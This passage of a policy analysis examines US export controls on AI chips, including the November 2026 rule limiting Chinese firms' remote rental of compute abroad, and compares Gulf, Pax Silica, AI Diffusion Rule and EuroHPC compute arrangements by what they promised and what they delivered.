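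The strongest reason to allow rental is that the United States can later cut off access. It cannot take back a chip it has sold to China, but it can press a data centre to disconnect a customer. Tan reports the view that Washington can use this power only once. Using it early would give up leverage for a small gain and encourage the Chinese government to speed up its own chip production. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

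Opponents reply that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip while allowing its use. Military planners and intelligence analysts can do much of their work on rented compute, and Chinese AI companies can use it to compete with American ones. Rental may also weaken the American position in negotiations, because China has less reason to make concessions for chips its companies can already use abroad.

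Both sides' claims about leverage can be right. Rental lets the United States cut off China's access to the chips later, but it also makes US licences for physical chips less valuable. The leverage depends on the size of the rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a leading one. Cutting off a million H100e would remove between a fifth and a third of China's compute, according to the estimates in the table.

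### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to a company from a restricted country. This covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or about two dozen other countries, including Russia and Iran. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule, which is meant to stop these companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres elsewhere.

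The limit is easier to picture in chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. INF Tech's deal is about seven times the limit, and Tencent's is about 45 times the limit.

Lawyers describe the limit in slightly different ways. National Law Review (2026) writes of compute for "a company", while Holland & Knight refers to "entities" in the plural. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to keep a running total for each group of related customers. The difference would matter for a site where ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s, because each would be below the limit but their combined use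 would be four times the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among buildings, because the rule counts chips together across sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would seriously hinder training, where the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be less of a problem for running finished models for separate groups of users.

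The rule also covers indirect customers. If a Singaporean company rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the compute counts as Chinese. Suppliers must ask the data centre for its customer checks. If it refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive must then get BIS's permission.

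Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The delay applies only to these existing arrangements, although some news reports say that it applies to the whole rule. BIS will judge applications one at a time, without presuming that it will approve or deny them.

BIS also says that an older rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it urges companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. This could mean that some of the largest past deals were unlawful, since ChinaTalk's estimate includes clusters dedicated to a single Chinese company. In May 2026, Tan had called such rentals "perfectly legal". Shortly before the new rule, Nvidia set a similar threshold, telling data centres that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese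 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

Compute used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. These systems choose which products or videos to show each user, so the exemption could be valuable to ByteDance. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates text, images or software. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is and how much compute it uses. Katten points out a possible contradiction, because the introduction to the rule says that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exemption will also be hard to police, since the same chips can be used to rank videos and to train language models.

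A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries pose a higher risk of smuggling. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported in July 2025 that an earlier draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month which chips they shipped, how many and to whom. These reports will give BIS a record of chip shipments to Southeast Asia that customs statistics do not provide.

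The largest remaining gap is rental inside the United States, because the rule controls chip exports and chips that stay in the country are never exported. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS control remote access to chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. IAPS warns that the Senate version covers only customers who rent bare machines, so a Chinese company could still train a model on a service that manages the machines for it.

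### The first weeks

The first visible effect came within about a week. CNA reported that Dell and Supermicro were telling buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their servers ship. A person familiar with the matter told Indian Defense News that the shipments could eventually be released, but nobody has given a date. The pause seems to go further than the rule requires, because it may also delay projects for American companies that would qualify for the exemption.

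Some bankers also reacted by halting about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, that sum would buy about 28,000 H100e, less than 3% of the estimated one million.

Chinese companies expect to lose compute. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba said it might have to change some plans for data centres abroad. Companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down such effects, but Tencent's statement is more credible because the company was giving its own investors bad news.

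An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese AI developers, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The article also reports that Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms without obvious Chinese ties. Industry insiders think this will be risky and that large enough clusters will be hard to find.

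The pause is also an imperfect test of the rule's effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who returned about two weeks later, had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, so Nvidia had political reasons to look strict. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, so some of the disruption may end once BIS explains the procedure.

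The evidence so far concerns new chips. Nobody has reported how much of the compute that Chinese companies were already renting has been switched off, and data centres have until February to apply for licences. BIS has not published any licensing decisions, so it is unclear whether it will approve most applications or hardly any. The United States also has limited power over chips that are already installed. Its main threat to an operator that ignores the rule is to refuse it future chips, which matters much less to a company that is not expanding.

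The October forecast of 2.8 million H100e of remote access by the end of 2027 predates the rule, so researchers can later compare it with what happened. If remote access is still near 1 million H100e by then, the rule could explain the difference, but so could Nvidia's chip shortage or a forecast that was too high to begin with.

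## Compute-sharing agreements: what was promised and what was delivered

The November 2026 rule made Nvidia's chips harder to get in Southeast Asia, but BIS kept easier licensing terms for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Buyers on an approved list there still need no licence, and BIS presumes approval of other applications, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The UAE has an access agreement with the United States, one of several arrangements in which governments have promised chips or computing time.

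The table compares what each arrangement promised with what was publicly known to have arrived by late November 2026. It includes the AI Diffusion Rule, which is a regulation rather than an agreement, because BIS wrote into it the quantities and checks that most of the agreements lack. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Arrangement | Date | Promised | US licence | Chips delivered | Capacity running | Quantities, audits, penalties |
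|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE partnership | May 2025 | 5 GW campus, 1 GW in the first phase | Up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025), then licence-free for approved buyers (July 2026) | First batch in May 2026, number unpublished | None announced, first 200 MW due in 2026 | Power capacity only, customer checks, no announced penalties |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain and Nvidia) | May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | No published figure | No published figure | Power capacity, and 18,000 chips in the first phase |
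| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | None | None | None | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | A quota for each of about 150 countries | Never applied | None | None | All three |
| EuroHPC | 2021 (current regulation) | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Not needed | About 24,000 in its largest machine | Yes | Budget and time shares, audits, funding cuts |
| EU AI gigafactories | Announced February 2025 | About 100,000 chips each | Not needed | None | None | Target size only |

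### The United Arab Emirates

On 15 May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. G42, the UAE's main AI company, will build and run the campus with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved the computing for American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and promised tighter checks on customers. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

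The announcement gives the size of the campus in electrical power. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. At roughly 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, it would hold about 500,000 chips, or 1.25 million H100e. That is about 6% of the AI compute that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The reported cost of $30 billion is plausible, since that much compute would cost about $22 billion at the server prices in the Supermicro smuggling case.

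The agreement did not remove the need for export licences, which BIS had required for the UAE since 2023. The United States approved the first sales under the partnership in November 2025, six months after the agreement. ServerNews reports that it allowed the leading AI companies of the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent. If a GB300 counts as one chip, that is about 87,500 H100e for each country. Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two Blackwell chips, which would double the figure. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the UAE's share would draw 70 to 140 megawatts. Filling the first 200 megawatts of the campus would therefore require American companies to bring in more chips under their own licences.

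The approval depended on security assurances and what officials called a "Regulated Technology Environment", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American policymakers check its clusters for misuse, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*. Such a system would be a stronger check than a warehouse inspection because it would cover how the chips are used as well as where they are. Neither government has published any results from it.

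On 8 May 2026, almost a year after the unveiling, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and more were on the way. The ambassador gave no number, so the delivery could have been anything from a few hundred chips to most of the 35,000.

#### The July 2026 rule

BIS opened the route much wider on 10 July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS sorts countries into groups, and it had been enforcing the licence requirement for AI chips on three of them. It took the UAE out of the one that had triggered the requirement, then wrote a separate clause that kept the requirement for the UAE, with exceptions for three kinds of buyer:

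- government agencies of the UAE, though not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule does not limit how many chips these buyers can import. It does not make advanced chips licence-free for the whole UAE, although press reports had described it that way, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out. A private Emirati company outside the list still needs a licence, and so does MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, though BIS says it will look favourably on exports involving MGX.

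The expiry date gives the United States some leverage over G42. If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to BIS to keep their status. BIS doesn't explain in the rule what that would involve. BIS can penalise the companies without proving a breach by letting the approval lapse. The deadline also means investors in a data centre built to run for many years can count on free access to chips for only nine months.

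BIS expects the rule to cut licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Buyers probably gain more from the time saved. Microsoft and OpenAI had waited months for licences to send chips to their Emirati data centres, according to ServerNews's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

The same reporting says that the decision followed the UAE's help in the American military campaign against Iran, and BIS mentions that help in the rule. The Journal also described business ties between Emirati investors and a cryptocurrency company part-owned by President Trump, which critics could see as a conflict of interest. No one has shown that those ties affected the decision. But a war and a year of lobbying took place between the May 2025 agreement and the July 2026 rule, so it is hard to credit the rule to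 the agreement alone.

#### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The first 200 megawatts of the UAE cluster does not appear to be online yet. In January 2026 G42 said it expected chips within months and would use them to start this capacity. In May the ambassador said it would come online "very soon". On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42 still expected to start in 2026 but had given no date. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company who says that work never stopped and describes the phase as almost finished. At the end of November, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) still described the cluster in the future tense.

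The war accounts for some of the uncertainty. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters in September that the government was revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites. G42 says work is going as planned. Two of Reuters' sources expect the first phase to stay where it is, with some added protection.

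Splitting the later phases across separate sites would make the campus less useful for training large models, because chips work best close together. It would also raise costs, since each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. The National's commentary *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned.

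Electricity data could provide a check independent of company statements. The UAE's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to figures in the same commentary. At full load, 200 megawatts would use 1.75 terawatt-hours a year, raising that total by more than half, while a half-empty building would add less. The UAE has also been adding power for the campus, including a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres, so the electricity shortages that hold up American projects are less likely to explain a delay there.

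### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's arrangement began as a company deal. Its state investment fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain then agreed with Nvidia to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UA.News also reports that Gulf states have brought in Nvidia, Microsoft and other American companies while their state funds finance data centres in the United States.

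At 2 kilowatts each, those 18,000 chips would use about 36 megawatts, or 7% of the promised capacity. The promise was for "up to" that capacity, so a much smaller amount would still be consistent with it. The November 2025 licence allowed almost twice as many GB300s as the first phase needed, so the licence limit did not constrain that phase. The US and Saudi governments signed a broader AI partnership in the same month, so it is impossible to tell from the dates whether the agreement led to the licence or the governments negotiated both as one package.

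In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for another 84-megawatt project. Humain aims to have more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, about 70 times the capacity of that project. Neither Humain nor either government has published a count of chips delivered.

Saudi Arabia also got no equivalent of the July rule, so its companies still need individual licences. The two countries started with the same approved quantity in the same month, but since July G42 has been able to buy without a limit, while Humain has not. If chip imports to the two countries now diverge, the export rules would explain the difference better than the original agreements, which were similarly ambitious.

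### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, among friendly countries. The UAE joined in January 2026. In November, nine American partners, including the UAE, pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

Pax Silica is a declaration of shared aims with no chip quotas, so it has no deliveries to count. It could affect where chips go only through easier licences or larger investments. The UAE got its first approval two months before joining, so membership can't have caused it.

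Membership in Pax Silica has not protected countries from new restrictions either. Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign, but the November 2026 rule still added a licence requirement for Singapore. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval, because the rule bars them from one of the two ways to have advanced chips made without a licence. These restrictions are about what one would expect, since Pax Silica would score at or near zero on the depth scale that economists use for trade agreements.

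### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS tried to decide in advance how much compute each country could import. The rule set out how to count that compute, who would be exempt and what would happen when a country reached its limit.

The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could import chips freely. About 150 countries had quotas, according to *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025). BIS continued to presume it would refuse licences for China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

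The quotas worked as a switch in the licensing policy. BIS would presume approval for a country in the middle tier until its imports reached the quota, and would then refuse further applications, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. The quota for most of these countries was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and

790,000,000 / 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s

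A government that signed an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security could double its country's quota. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, counting from 1 January 2025, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Small orders did not count against the quota.

Companies could also become approved operators, whose chips didn't count against the host country's quota. A "universal" operator from the United States or an allied country could build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American operator also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. A "national" operator could come from any country not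 under an arms embargo, and had a separate chip limit for each country where it built. Both had to meet security standards for their buildings, staff, networks and suppliers.

An American operator with one million chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and its allies combined. It could put the other 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, including the UAE, so it would need at least four countries to use the whole allowance. Under that limit, an operator that wanted 500,000 chips in Stargate UAE would need more than 7 million worldwide.

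G42's licence for 35,000 GB300s, or at least 87,500 H100e, would also have exceeded the ordinary quota for the whole country. The complete 1-gigawatt cluster would have been about 25 times the quota. The UAE agreement was therefore possible at its announced scale only if the quotas did not apply or BIS made a large exception.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS objected that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although Commerce was acting as if it had been rescinded. The GAO also decided that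 the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The rescission in November 2026 removed the quotas, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the approved-operator scheme for data centres. It also removed a separate control on the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced AI models.

The rule was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without governing any licence decision. A researcher who scored its text the way economists score trade agreements would record a very deep system of quotas, audits and penalties for that whole period. A regression on those scores would show that depth had no effect on chip flows, but the reason would be that officials never applied the text. The same problem can occur with treaties, where it is easier to miss because few governments announce that they have stopped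 applying a provision.

This case says little about whether quotas would have worked, apart from the possible rush of orders into Malaysia before the May deadline.

### EuroHPC and pooled computing

EuroHPC's members buy supercomputers together and divide up the computing time, so nobody has to negotiate over individual shipments. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation provides up to €3.1 billion from the EU budget for 2021 to 2027. Member countries are supposed to match that, and private members are supposed to contribute €900 million, for a total of about €7 billion. Several non-EU countries also take part.

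The regulation gives the EU a share of the time on each machine in proportion to its share of the costs, up to half for the largest machines. The countries that host and co-finance the machine divide the rest. If the EU pays half the cost of a machine and a small country pays 10% of the other half, that country gets 5% of the time. Researchers in any participating country can apply for the EU's share through open calls judged by experts. Commercial users can get up to a fifth of the EU's share. If a country doesn't pay what it promised, the European Commission can cut the EU's contribution.

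These commitments are easier to enforce than those in an access agreement because the machine's scheduling software records who used it and for how long, and a country that doesn't get its hours has a strong reason to complain.

EuroHPC has delivered working machines. LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, opened in 2022 with about 11,900 AMD processors. The EU and a group of countries led by Finland, including Poland, Estonia and Iceland, paid for it. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia processors of the same generation as the H100. It cost about €500 million, of which EuroHPC paid half and the German federal and state governments a quarter each. AI developers use the machines. The French company Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, EuroHPC's machine in Bologna, in its 2023 paper on the language model Mistral 7B.

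The quantities are small by the standards of the AI industry. JUPITER has roughly 24,000 H100 equivalents, about 0.1% of the 20 million sold worldwide, and AI developers share them with climate scientists, physicists and other researchers. Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud company gave it access to more computing power than JUPITER has.

Pooling probably added more for small countries than for large ones. Estonia or Iceland would not have bought a machine like LUMI alone, so some of their researchers' access to thousands of processors came from the agreement. Germany has long bought large supercomputers and might well have built something like JUPITER without EuroHPC, perhaps later or smaller. In that case, EuroHPC's half of the money partly subsidized a machine Germany wanted anyway.

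Pooling can also give countries access to chips that export controls limit them from importing. The Diffusion Rule put Finland in the top tier but Poland and Estonia in the middle tier, which had quotas. Researchers in Warsaw and Tallinn could still have used the LUMI supercomputer because its processors were in Finland. If BIS had enforced the rule, joint machines in top-tier countries would have become more valuable to the 17 EU members outside the top tier.

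In February 2025 the European Commission announced a much larger next step, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. One gigafactory with Blackwell chips would have about ten times JUPITER's computing power. The gigafactories are still plans, and an expression of interest commits nobody to pay. EuroHPC's record with publicly funded machines is weak evidence about projects that need paying customers and billions in private money.

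### Whether the agreement or the licence moved the chips

The export licence was the immediate cause of the first delivery to the UAE. No announced shipment under the partnership arrived in the six months before the approval, and the first arrived six months after it. It is harder to tell whether the agreement led to the licence.

There are good reasons to think the agreement contributed. G42 made security commitments that the United States treated as a condition, and the July 2026 rule cites the May 2025 framework. But parts of the bargain predate May 2025. G42 had reportedly agreed to stop working with China in exchange for American technology while it was preparing its deal with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. A study that dated the agreement to May 2025 would include the effects of those earlier promises in its baseline.

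Some of the chips might have reached the UAE without any agreement. BIS had presumed approval for most buyers in countries such as the UAE since 2023, the country had money and electricity, and American cloud companies already had data centres there. But companies waited months for licences, which suggests that the presumption didn't bring quick access. Ordinary licensing would probably have let in American companies' chips slowly, and the partnership probably mattered most for G42, whose past ties with China made it the least likely to get a licence on its own. The scale of the campus also seems hard to explain without political backing from both governments.

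As long as Nvidia can't meet its orders, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for other buyers, most likely American companies building at home. The partnership may not have changed who owns or uses many of these chips, because the governments reserved the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers. OpenAI, for example, could use chips in Abu Dhabi or in Texas. The most certain effect is on where the chips are, with some shift in control towards G42.

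If the United States had refused, the UAE might have looked elsewhere. According to ServerNews, Huawei tried to sell it AI chips. But Huawei can't make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it could hardly have supplied a gigawatt-scale campus. The possibility of buying from Huawei was probably more useful to the UAE in negotiations than as a real source of compute.

American policy could still undo part of the effect. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Eight of the ten named companies that can import chips into the UAE without a licence are American, so a tax could cut shipments even if BIS changed no export rules.

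No published study statistically estimates how much the US–UAE partnership, the Saudi deals or Pax Silica changed chip flows. Researchers can't produce a convincing estimate yet because only the UAE has announced a delivery, and the first came in May 2026. Governments also choose partners that already want to build, which makes it hard to separate an agreement's effect from existing plans. A large campus should eventually stand out in customs data, even though the customs codes are broad.

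The July 2026 rule is a better starting point than the signing ceremony because it has an exact date and neighbouring countries did not get the same treatment. Researchers could compare Taiwan's exports of servers and processor boards to the UAE with those to Saudi Arabia, before and after 10 July. This comparison would be rough because the war damaged data centres in the UAE and both countries were waiting for orders placed months earlier. If BIS lets G42's approval lapse in April 2027, a fall in shipments to the UAE but not to Saudi Arabia would be stronger evidence that the licence-free access mattered.
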